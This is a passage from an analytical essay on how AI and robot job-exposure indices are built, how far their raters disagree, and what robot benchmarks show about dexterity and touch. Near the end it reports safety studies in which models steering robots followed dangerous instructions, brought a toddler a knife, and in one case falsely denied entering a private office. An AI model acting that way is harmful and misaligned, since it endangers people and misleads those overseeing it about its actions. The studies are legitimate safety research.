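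Cheaper robots would still face the obstacles Anthropic lists, which are limited capabilities, customer preferences, and regulation. Many firms expect to buy robots despite present prices, and InternetUA reports business surveys suggesting that the rate of robot use in the United States could nearly double within three years. That is compatible with the 0.3 percent, because a small number can double and still be small, and because firms may buy robots for reasons other than wages, such as a shortage of applicants.

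### Fifty years of wages and employment

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also compared occupations from 1977 onwards. Jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment than other jobs. Anthropic estimates that each year robots became able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't.

That pace adds little each year. Robots can't yet do about 26 percent of physical work, and 2 percent of that is roughly half a percentage point. Ten more years at the same rate would raise the share that robots can do from 74 to about 79 percent. The calculation treats the remaining tasks as no harder than the ones robots can already do, but handling soft objects or feeling for a vein may well be harder. A breakthrough in robot hands would make progress faster than this estimate.

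The comparison supports the index, since a score unrelated to robots' abilities would be unlikely to correlate with half a century of losses. It is much weaker evidence that robots caused the losses, because the most exposed workers are disproportionately men with less education and lower pay, who also faced competition from imports over the same decades. Anthropic notes in its report on language models and the labour market that studies of industrial robots and employment have reached opposing conclusions.

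Timing is also a problem, because someone who rates jobs in 2026 knows which robots succeeded. Engineers tend to build robots for work that is repetitive, well measured and expensive to staff, and employers may have been cutting those jobs anyway by moving factories abroad or simplifying products. A stricter test of prediction would score each occupation using only what people knew in 1977, then compare the scores with what happened later.

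The historical result doesn't show whether dexterity protected workers from losing their jobs. If nurses and repairers kept their jobs while machine operators lost theirs, dexterity could be the reason, but so could patients' growing demand for care or the need to repair a broken boiler where it stands. Testing the dexterity explanation would require a measure of touch and handwork separate from other tasks that are difficult for robots.

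### Sewing, nursing, driving and packing

The three robot scores rank occupations in broadly similar ways. Sartor and colleagues compared them on the 332 occupations covered by Webb's older classification. Their index correlates at 0.79 with Webb's and 0.77 with Anthropic's, and those two correlate at 0.70 with each other. All three score construction, factory and transport work well above office work, so most of the agreement probably comes from the difference between physical and desk jobs.

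Driving ranks high on both of the new indices, for different reasons. Heavy truck drivers are seventh on the MIT index, and bus drivers are among the top 20, because driving needs spatial orientation, depth perception and precise control. The links between driving and these abilities would have been just as strong before anyone had built a self-driving car, so the MIT index can't reflect that advance. Anthropic's index follows demonstrations, and taxi drivers are among its most exposed workers because cars already drive themselves on public roads, the least predictable setting on its scale.

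Warehouse packers are at the top of Anthropic's index alongside taxi drivers. The MIT team's average for transport and material moving, the job family that includes packers, is 1.01 standard deviations above the mean, and warehousing ranks 20th of 250 industries. Both methods give the expected answer here because packing is physical and warehouses can standardize their boxes and shelves. A packer may feel whether a box is properly closed, but a company can remove that need by redesigning the box, which an employer can't do with a patient.

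Nursing's rating depends on what an index assumes about robots. On the MIT index, healthcare practitioners, the family that includes nurses, average 0.06, almost exactly the mean of all occupations, because handwork raises their scores while reading, reasoning and talking lower them. Anthropic puts nursing among the least exposed physical jobs because present robots can do little of the work, even in highly controlled surroundings. 최 attributes the low rating to direct contact with patients and delicate handwork.

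The indices differ most on other clinical jobs. According to Sartor and colleagues, dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on their index but near zero on Anthropic's. A dentist needs steady hands, fine control and near vision, and the MIT method counts each of those toward exposure. No robot that Anthropic's method would count has done much of a dentist's work. Bank tellers and gambling cage workers score higher on Anthropic's index, presumably because machines that count and dispense cash are common.

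Hand sewing should produce a similar split, though probably a smaller one. Its third place on the MIT index agrees with the 0.99 probability of automation that Frey and Osborne gave it, but neither figure depends on whether a robot has ever sewn a hem by hand. On Anthropic's scale, the task would score 1 out of 3 if a robot could do it only at a specially designed workstation, and 0 if nobody has shown such a robot. Driving on an open road scores 3. The Anthropic study lists human-level dexterity among the obstacles to automation, and passing a needle through loose cloth requires a lot of it. A hand sewer therefore probably ranks well below a taxi driver on Anthropic's index, although the MIT index ranks hand sewing above every driving job.

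## Whether the scores agree and what they measure

The robot scores agree with one another mostly because they all separate physical jobs from desk jobs. Software indices also tend to agree, and researchers sometimes treat this as a sign of accuracy. For example, *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the US think tank EIG, analyses the labour market using five exposure measures and argues that the consistent results strengthen its findings. This argument works if the measures are independent attempts to capture exposure to AI, but it is much weaker if they all capture something simpler, such as how much of a job is mental work.

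### Mental work under another name

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested this possibility on 773 occupations. Rai correlated both the index by Felten and colleagues and the GPT-4 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with three simpler measures of what a job involves.

| Simpler measure | Felten and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | +0.85 | +0.70 |
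| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 |

The two exposure scores correlate at 0.86. The Felten index is even more closely related to manual ability, with a correlation of −0.91, so how manual a job is accounts for 83 percent of the variation in its Felten score.

The AI applications behind the Felten index also behave almost like a single application. Rai used principal component analysis, which looks for the combination of variables that captures the most variation, and found that one factor captured about 88 percent of it. This helps explain why the ranking hardly changed when Felten and colleagues dropped the image and sound applications.

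Rai then found that jobs with higher scores pay more, but when Rai held cognitive ability constant, higher exposure went with lower pay on both scores. Holding routine work constant hardly changed the result. This fits the view that the scores had been standing in for cognitive ability. The reversal needs some caution, because when two measures correlate at 0.85, few jobs are high on one and low on the other, and a regression has little evidence for separating them.

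These findings don't prove that the scores are wrong about AI, since language models read and write, and an accurate measure of what they can do should give high scores to jobs full of reading and writing. But the results depend heavily on the scoring method. Webb's patent-based score correlates at 0.03 with the Felten index, −0.03 with the GPT-4 ratings and 0.13 with cognitive ability, and its relation to wages doesn't reverse. Rai did not test whether Webb's score is valid, so its independence from the others doesn't show that it is more accurate.

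A low score for a manual job may mean only that the work isn't mental. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* used GPT-4.1-mini to rate all 18,796 O\*NET tasks on several scales for an AI agent that operates a computer. Hand sewers came 917th of 923 occupations on a combination of four scales, though the MIT robot index ranks them third. One scale measured how digital a task is, and another measured how little it needs the physical world. The two correlated at 0.978 across occupations, so the second added almost no information.

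The physical scale also combined handling things, being there in person and "sensory input beyond a screen" in a single rating. A phlebotomist's sense of touch and a security guard's presence at a door could therefore earn the same score. The same analysis showed that an elaborate index may add little to basic facts about a job. O\*NET's ratings for computer use and physical demand explained 85 percent of the variation in the Felten index across 781 occupations.

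### Exposure and working conditions

If exposure mostly reflects how physical a job is, it should also track the discomforts of physical work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compared the two software scores with 21 O\*NET ratings of hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion in 754 occupations. Within the same broad job family, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the GPT-4 ratings was 0.35 standard deviations lower on the combined score for these conditions. The difference was 0.53 for the Felten index.

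Bodily effort accounted for much of this association. When Yu added a score for climbing, kneeling, bending and standing, the figure for the GPT-4 ratings shrank from −0.343 to −0.093 on a slightly smaller set of 736 occupations. With education, training and wages also added, it was −0.095, and the 95 percent range included zero. The Felten index kept a weaker association of −0.186. The pattern therefore adds little to what O\*NET already records about physical effort.

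Yu found no clear relation between the GPT-4 ratings and repetitive or machine-paced work (−0.102, with a range that included zero), although an older theory holds that machines take over repetitive jobs. Jobs where workers have little say over their tasks scored clearly lower. The 21 ratings also include cramped and awkward workspaces, which Frey and Osborne had treated as an obstacle to machines, but none covers touch or precise handwork.

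Construction labourers and housekeeping cleaners belong to a group of 286 occupations, covering 41 million jobs, with harsher conditions and low scores on both software indices. Labourers are in the group mainly because their work is dirty and outdoors, and cleaners mainly because theirs is repetitive and gives them little discretion. Yu warns that a low score doesn't protect a job from robots or from software that assigns and monitors work.

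### Which tasks get counted

A low score for construction could mean that AI does construction tasks badly, or that few of them are classed as ones AI could attempt. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence to distinguish these explanations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They first asked GPT-4 which O\*NET tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10 percent. This kept 11,768 of 18,786 tasks and dropped the purely physical ones.

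GPT-5 then wrote short examples of the remaining tasks, and each example had to be answerable in text alone. Forty-one language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered examples from 6,648 of the tasks. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The models earned such a grade 60 percent of the time.

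| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Number of grades |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 920 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 665 |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1,060 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 5,235 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 5,755 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 600 |

Among tasks that passed GPT-4's screen, the models succeeded on 68.4 percent in construction and 55.6 percent in computing, so poor performance can't explain why software indices score construction so low. The difference arises earlier, when GPT-4 screens the tasks. For example, if 20 percent of construction tasks and 90 percent of computing tasks passed (these shares are invented), the successes would amount to 14 percent of all construction tasks (0.20 × 68.4) and 50 percent of all computing tasks (0.90 × 55.6).

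The construction tasks that passed were probably mostly written work, such as estimates, safety notes and instructions to a crew. The 68 percent therefore describes writing about building work and doesn't indicate how well any machine would lay a floor. Sartor and colleagues likewise observe that language-model measures largely exclude physical tasks by design. The newest models in the comparison date from August 2025, so current systems should do better in every row, but the comparison would still include no floor-laying tasks.

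### How far the raters disagree

GPT-4 classified the tasks in that study, and another model might have classified them differently. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models rate the same tasks using the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement fell as low as 57 percent. The choice of model also affected estimates of AI's effect on the labour market, with one county-level estimate changing from a clear negative effect to an unclear positive one.

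Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of a work activity and an occupational group. They weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their own jobs. The models ranked jobs similarly, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but differed in the level of exposure they assigned. The share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 was under 0.1 percent according to one model and 38 percent according to another.

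The large spread comes partly from the 0.5 cut-off. Average exposure ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46, but a small increase can move many jobs above 0.5 when most sit just below it. Changing the rubric had a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half the time on a task instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, while the ranking of jobs stayed nearly the same.

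Rankings changed little when the same model was asked the same question again. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their consistency was 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Rewording the prompt lowered it to 0.85. Switching between versions of Google's models lowered it to 0.75, about as much as switching between companies did. Rerunning one model therefore tests only the smallest of these sources of disagreement.

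Whether the disagreement matters depends on how researchers use the scores. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed occupations had fallen by about 2 percent relative to less exposed ones since 2022, and the figure was nearly the same with each of the nine models' scores. The decline had begun before ChatGPT. Before the researchers adjusted for jobs that people can do from home, job advertisements showed a fall in more exposed occupations with all nine sets of scores. After the adjustment, seven sets showed a clear rise and two a slight fall. Exposure and home working correlate at 0.82, so the adjustment left little variation to analyse, and the result depended on which model had scored the occupations.

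The index also partly reflects the use of office software in general. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure were 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI software than workers at the 25th. The gap fell to 14.9 points when Henseke and colleagues held constant the use of other workplace technology, such as decision-support and information-sharing software, so about a third of the link between exposure and reported AI use reflects digital work of any kind. Exposure had no clear relation to the use of automated machinery, as expected of an index for chatbots. This is a reason not to read the index as a measure of automation as a whole.

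### How much credit to give

Some differences between indices come from scoring conventions that raters don't control. The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues gives half credit to a task that needs extra software or image processing. Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit and counted the American workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The table gives the counts, in millions, for the 2023 index and for two versions of their own.

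| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image processing | 2023 index | MIT index | MIT index adjusted to records of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 index can yield 5.5 million exposed workers or 74.1 million without any change in what GPT-4 thought of a single task.

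Adjusting scores to match records of AI use changes which workers count as exposed, as well as how many. Mouchel and colleagues adjusted the 2023 index using conversations with Claude, whose users do mostly office work. Of the lowest-paid fifth of workers, 4.7 percent were in exposed occupations under the 2023 index and 0.5 percent under the adjusted one. In the highest-paid fifth, the share rose from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. The score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, probably because they have to be in the room to examine a child.

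A low score also doesn't mean that nobody uses AI for the work. The adjusted index gave zero to 304 of the 1,288 tasks in its calibration data with clear evidence of Claude use. Most of these tasks include some drafting or record-keeping, but other work takes up most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues advise reading low scores in physical and low-paid jobs as a lack of documented uses for AI, because their news and research sources include little about such work.

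### Noise and shared gaps

Henseke and colleagues write each rating as a sum of four parts:

G(*r*) = G\* + *b* + δ(*r*) + *u*(*r*)

G(*r*) is rater *r*'s rating of an activity in an occupation, and G\* is the activity's true exposure. All raters share the error *b*. δ(*r*) is the rater's systematic leaning, which models from the same company or of the same version may share, and *u*(*r*) is the remaining error, including chance.

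Averaging shrinks the errors that differ between raters. About three quarters of the variation in the ratings lay between activities and a quarter between raters. Averaging nine raters divides the second part by nine, and the reliability of the average is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25/9) ≈ 0.96

A single rater's reliability is 0.75, so the gain is large. But every rater's score for an activity includes the same *b*, which the calculation can't separate from true differences between activities. *b* therefore counts towards the 0.75, and a panel of 900 models would not remove any of it.

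Henseke and colleagues suggest that the models may share beliefs about AI because they learned from the same articles. A gap in a database also leads raters to make similar errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can do 20 percent of what drawing blood requires because it can't find veins by touch. Three raters who see only the words "Draw blood from veins" put the figure at 50, 60 and 70 percent. They agree fairly well, but their average of 60 percent is 40 points too high. Adding more raters would make that average more precise without correcting the error.

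Using human raters instead of models wouldn't solve this. Henseke and colleagues' index correlates at 0.758 with the human ratings published by Eloundou and colleagues and at 0.753 with the GPT-4 ratings, which suggests that the agreement doesn't depend on comparing models only with other models. But the people and GPT-4 judged the same O\*NET statements, so their agreement can't show what those statements omit.

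Indices can also disagree without being independent. Webb's score is almost unrelated to the Felten index, yet Webb also worked from O\*NET's task statements. Indices built from the same source can leave out the same things and still rank jobs differently.

Finding a gap that the indices share takes information from outside O\*NET. Researchers could have the same raters score a job twice, once from O\*NET's text and once from a description by someone who had watched the work and noted what people do by touch. The change in the score would show how much the omission matters for that job. The change would probably be small for a chatbot index, because a task such as drawing blood scores zero either way, but it could be large for an index of present-day robots.

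### The case for rankings

Defenders of the indices reply that most users need only a ranking of jobs, and that the ranking is robust even where the scores themselves are not. There is good evidence for this. All nine models put professional and clerical jobs at least 31 percentile points above manual, care and sales jobs. Henseke and colleagues also applied their method to an OECD survey with different questions, and the results correlated at 0.94 with the British ones across broad groups of jobs. At the usual half credit, the adjusted index of Mouchel and colleagues ranks occupations much as the 2023 index does, with a correlation of 0.92.

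The ranking is less secure in some places than these figures suggest. If tasks that need extra software or image processing get no credit, the same correlation between the two indices falls to 0.54. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, report that scores from the three models in the study by Yin and colleagues differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, while scores for purely physical and purely language-based jobs were stable. Nursing mixes mental and physical work, so its rank is likely to depend more on the choice of model than that of roofing or translation.

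The rankings are stable at the manual end because all nine models in the British study put physical strength and physical stamina last among 44 work activities, and the lowest-ranked occupations are those with the least reading and writing. That order is right for chatbots, but the study's index correlates at −0.47 with Webb's robot score and at −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so a job near the bottom for one technology tends to be nearer the top for another. Elementary storage jobs, which include warehouse work, came 76th of 78 occupations in the British ranking, and no model placed them higher than 71st. Anthropic's robot index ranks warehouse packers among the most exposed workers, but a retraining programme that followed the British order would reach them almost last.

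## Tests of machines on sight and touch

Warehouse work is one of the few kinds of handling that robots already do reliably. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots' performance on 14 tasks for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They counted only machines that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements or follow an operator. For each task, they assessed how often the best available robot of any shape succeeded, how fast it worked and whether it could deal with unfamiliar objects and places.

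| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
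| Production | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses; manoeuvring underwater |

Three of the four tasks in the last two rows are forms of travel. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm and has no contact forces to manage, while a robot reaching for a glass cannot be that far off.

Warehouse picking is the exception. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Vulcan works in an area without people, barely moves, and signals for help with the rare item it can't handle. The warehouse setting removes most of the variety a robot would meet in a home or on a building site.

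Reliability also depends on the object. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundry clients over three months, and 99 percent of the towels passed the quality check. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reports 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans.

Most robots that handle objects are also three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But a robot working at a quarter of human speed does only five hours' worth of a person's work in that time, so the longer day only partly makes up for the slower pace.

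### Recognizing things and keeping track of them

A general-purpose AI model can now set up a robot's sight quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, program a four-legged robot to find and fetch a beach ball. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the programming to the company's model Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team that had used an earlier Claude took 181 minutes, and the team without AI took 361.

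Opus 4.7's program detected the ball and moved the robot behind it, but couldn't steer the ball back. People using a handheld controller managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and adjust the next nudge. This comparison slightly overstates people's advantage, since the employees who tried to write a program for the same job also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. The hard part was continually correcting the robot's movements based on what the camera showed.

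Models have similar trouble keeping track of places. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models steer a four-legged robot with simple commands (forward, sideways, turn) while pretrained software moved the legs. The models periodically received a picture from the robot's front camera. The eleven tasks included walking to a table marked with a blue X, searching for a hidden red ball, and returning to the start from memory after all the markers had vanished. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across the tasks.

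The models did worst on tasks that needed a stable memory of the space, a sense of the robot's own position or a long plan made in advance. Progress between versions was uneven. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing from a picture that a turn was incomplete and correcting it, but at finding a way around walls it couldn't see, it scored 3 percent, down from 15 percent for Opus 4.6.

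O*NET rates this second kind of problem separately, as spatial orientation, and the MIT robot index gives it the highest total of all 52 abilities. The tests suggest that performance depends on the machine. Purpose-built navigation systems already drive cars and carry goods, while general language models still get lost in a walled arena.

Inspection is harder to judge because a robot can record an image without interpreting it. The underwater vehicles in Epoch AI's top category can film pipes and cables at depths up to 300 metres, and Rivière and Denain count video capture as success. The vehicle replaces a diver, but a person or other software still has to decide whether a dark line on the pipe is a crack. Frey and Osborne's probability of 0.98 for inspectors concerned that decision, so these robots provide little evidence for or against that estimate.

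Researchers have tested software extensively on medical images, which are a simpler problem because software and radiologists work from the same completed scan. An inspector with a metal casting can turn it towards the light, wipe off the oil and look again. Good results on stored images therefore support the ratings of jobs that start from a stored image, but apply less well to jobs in which people have to decide where to look.

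### What a fingertip supplies

The skin of a fingertip senses, at the same time, how hard it is pressing and which way an object is pulling on it, which lets the person judge the object's weight. When an object starts to slide, the edges of the contact area slip before the middle does, and the hand tightens within about a tenth of a second, before the person decides to. People sense texture mostly through vibrations as the finger moves across a surface.

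A nurse can tell a springy vein from a firm tendon by compliance, which is how far a surface gives under pressure. How warm or cold a surface feels depends partly on heat flow, which is why metal feels colder than wood in the same room. Most of these signals arise only when the finger moves.

Finger dexterity depends heavily on touch signals from the fingertips. When researchers numb volunteers' fingertips, the volunteers can still move their fingers, but they squeeze objects harder than necessary and fumble small ones.

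The simplest touch sensor for a robot is a force sensor at the wrist, which measures the total push and twist on the hand but can't show which finger the force came from. Pressure arrays cover a fingertip with a grid of small cells whose electrical properties change when squeezed, giving a coarse map of the contact.

Camera-based sensors give much more detail. Each has a soft gel pad on the finger with a small camera behind it. When an object presses into the gel, coloured lights inside the finger illuminate the dent from different angles, and software works out the object's shape from the shading. Dots printed on the gel move when the object pulls sideways, and uneven movement among them is a sign that it may slip. These pads can detect finer details than human skin can, but they make fingers bulky and the gel wears out. Few sense temperature, which requires a separate element to measure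 how quickly heat drains away.

Touch sensors can map a dent in detail, but software has to learn which patterns indicate a vein, a loose screw or a ripe peach. It has far fewer recordings of touch than photographs to learn from. Each sensor design also records touch differently, so data from one robot hand doesn't transfer easily to another.

### Robots that do without touch

Some robots use sight alone to do tasks that seem to require touch. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the roboticist who devised a set of challenges meant to be beyond current machines. They included turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, both of which he expected to require force sensing. Robots at Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and no force sensors. The company had a person steer the robot through each task hundreds of times, then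 trained a model on the recordings.

A camera can record some of the effects of contact. A key that has missed the slot stops moving while the gripper slides forward, and a knife pressed too hard tears the bread. With enough examples, a model can learn how to respond to these visual signs. The training method may also favour solutions that rely on sight. An operator steering a robot from a distance usually can't feel what it touches, so the recordings contain only strategies that work by sight.

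These successes are narrower than they look on video. Rivière and Denain report that the robot turned its key about five times more slowly than a person would. It lined the key up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the model had learned those particular locks. The company's attempts at the challenges had an average success rate of about 52 percent. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which has force sensors, picks and stows varied goods far more reliably. But it also has a simpler job in a space designed for it, so the difference can't be credited to touch.

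Force readings don't guarantee success either. Berman and colleagues gave language models direct control of a simulated arm in a kitchen, with instructions such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, then chose the next movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often than older ones, but usually failed before completing the task.

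The force readings may have helped so little partly because the arm was designed so that the model got them only after each movement, too late to tighten its grip if a plate slipped along the way. Berman and colleagues also paused the simulation while the models worked out their next step. They estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while current models can issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Human hands correct a slip in a small fraction of that time. A slow model therefore needs a fast lower-level controller to benefit much from touch.

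Neither of these cases isolates the contribution of touch. That requires comparing two versions of the same robot, one with the touch signal and one without, trained on the same examples and tested on the same objects. Robotics groups have run such comparisons on tasks like plugging in connectors, and they tend to find that touch helps most when the gripper hides the contact from the camera. The gains also depend on the amount of training data, since Physical Intelligence's results suggest that more demonstrations can partly make up for the lack of touch.

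The results also depend on when researchers remove the sensor. Switching it off in a robot that learned with it measures how much that robot relies on touch. Training a second robot without it measures whether other information could replace touch, which is the question that matters for automation. The first robot may fail badly while the second does perfectly well, because the second learned the task without touch.

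### Brackets in a factory, dishes in a simulator

Machines have improved since Epoch AI's February 2026 review. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette.

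*谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the new model outperformed the earlier one on three tasks that depend on contact. Success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, which requires steady pressure through a tool. An expert who had rated robots on the earlier model's results would have scored two of the three tasks at zero.

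The best-known result comes from car production lines. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese news report, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on active Mercedes-Benz lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model followed the overall sequence, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

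DeepMind described the trial as a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts it included, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts strongly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 80 to 99 percent. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it would be about 95 to 97 percent.

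The unit matters too. If the 96 percent refers to single parts and a container holds ten, the chance of filling it correctly is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

so a person would have to correct one container in three. At Vulcan's 99 percent or better, the same calculation gives at least 0.90. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can pick loose rigid parts in a working factory. It is weak evidence that an employer could leave it alone there.

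Household tasks remain harder for robots. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that robots failed about 88 percent of them, according to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a newer test in simulation that shows which parts of housework cause the trouble. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

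Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The firm then scored it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. It also walked the robot to its goal every time, as did every other model. These four tasks account for 40 of its successes, and the other 21 came from 50 episodes across five tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

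A piano key stays in place and responds the same way to any press that is hard enough. A plate can tip in the grip, and it has to fit between prongs that the hand may hide from view, so a person would place it by feel. Clothes change shape whenever something touches them. These differences could plausibly explain the results, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they do. Soft cloth is also hard to simulate, and real robots have already folded thousands of towels, so the laundry result may reflect the limits of the simulation as much as those of the robot.

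Physical tests show that general models have caught up with specialized ones at some handwork. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a safety test in which the evaluation group Robocurve gave models dangerous instructions on a real two-armed robot, such as dropping a power bank into a pot of water. The earlier GPT-6 Astra completed 62 percent of the attempts it made. MolmoAct2, an open model built for robots, completed 6 percent of its trials. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 percent but refused a fifth of the instructions, so its figure reflects its refusals as well as its skill.

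### The same situation in words and in a room

Many recent indices rely on language models to read a task description and judge how far a machine could do the task. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues compared how five Claude models handled six everyday scenarios as written hypotheticals with how they then handled them when steering a simulated robot and seeing through its camera.

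The models nearly always behaved helpfully, honestly and safely in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when steering the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. That denial is partly a failure of honesty, so poor perception doesn't explain all the failures in the study. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and warn that the rates don't reflect how often they would happen in ordinary use.

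A written scenario describes what the reader would otherwise have to see. It names the child and the knife, so the reader only has to know that the two don't belong together. O*NET's task statements also leave out the work of perceiving. "Draw blood from veins", for example, doesn't mention finding the vein.

Models didn't rate tasks in the study, so its relevance to the indices is an inference, and it is more relevant to some than others. For its robot index, Anthropic asked Claude whether anyone had demonstrated a robot doing the task, which Claude could answer from what it has read about robots even if its spatial perception is poor. The MIT index used a model to judge how closely robot touch relates to manual dexterity, and Dominski and colleagues asked a model how much of a task needs physical presence. Both judgments require an idea of what the work is like, which the models get only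 from words.

A model that overlooks the search for the vein will rate robots too high, while one trained on articles about last year's robots will rate them too low, as the toolbox lid shows. Researchers could measure these errors by asking raters to predict the success rates in the Artificial Analysis test before seeing the results. A rater working from the written instructions might well expect the melody to be harder than the dish. Schaal's theory would have ranked that pair correctly, since people differ more at music than at loading a dishwasher, but it would also have predicted trouble with walking, which every model managed.

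### What the tests do to the ratings

The robot indices' high scores for driving and warehouse work hold up well. Robots do both commercially, and the reasons Rivière and Denain give (tolerance for small errors on the road, a controlled space in the warehouse) match the difference between Anthropic's levels. Frey and Osborne identified handling irregular objects in cluttered spaces as an obstacle to automation. Robots overcame it in warehouses within 13 years, roughly the period Frey and Osborne allowed, but have not yet done so in homes.

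A single dexterity rating for each occupation seems a poor guide to what robots can do. The same simulated hands played the piano perfectly but almost never racked a dish, and one company's robots handle T-shirts far better than jeans. Results varied with how the object responded to touch, which a dexterity score doesn't record. A robot might therefore be able to place brackets in a tray years before it could dress a patient, even if the two jobs had identical dexterity scores.

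Touch has little effect on the MIT index, probably because of the gap in O*NET, but Physical Intelligence's robots give that result some support. They suggest that touch may matter less than one would think for moving objects, at least where a camera has a clear view and speed isn't important. The index's third-place ranking for hand sewers has no comparable support, because folding a towel doesn't involve pushing a needle through loose cloth and feeling it come out the other side.

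The results favour full credit instead of half for visual tasks that start from an existing image, but they don't justify it for tasks in which the worker moves around and chooses where to look. The rubrics don't distinguish between these two kinds of task.

Almost no tests measure whether a robot can use touch to find something out. The tests with keys, dishes, brackets and laundry measure whether a robot can move an object to the right place, which it can often do without knowing how the object feels. A nurse feeling for a vein or an inspector feeling for a burr isn't moving anything. Engineers of blood-drawing robots generally avoid the problem by locating veins with infrared light or ultrasound. If that works well enough, the missing touch rating will matter less to forecasts for phlebotomists than to descriptions of their work.

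A fair test of touch would block the robot's cameras and imaging, have it find a vein with a soft fingertip, and compare it with experienced nurses wearing blindfolds. The patients would need to have deep or fragile veins. Young volunteers like those in Matsumoto and colleagues' study would be a poor choice, because the nurses could see every vein they could feel.

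## Tests of machines on reading and influencing people

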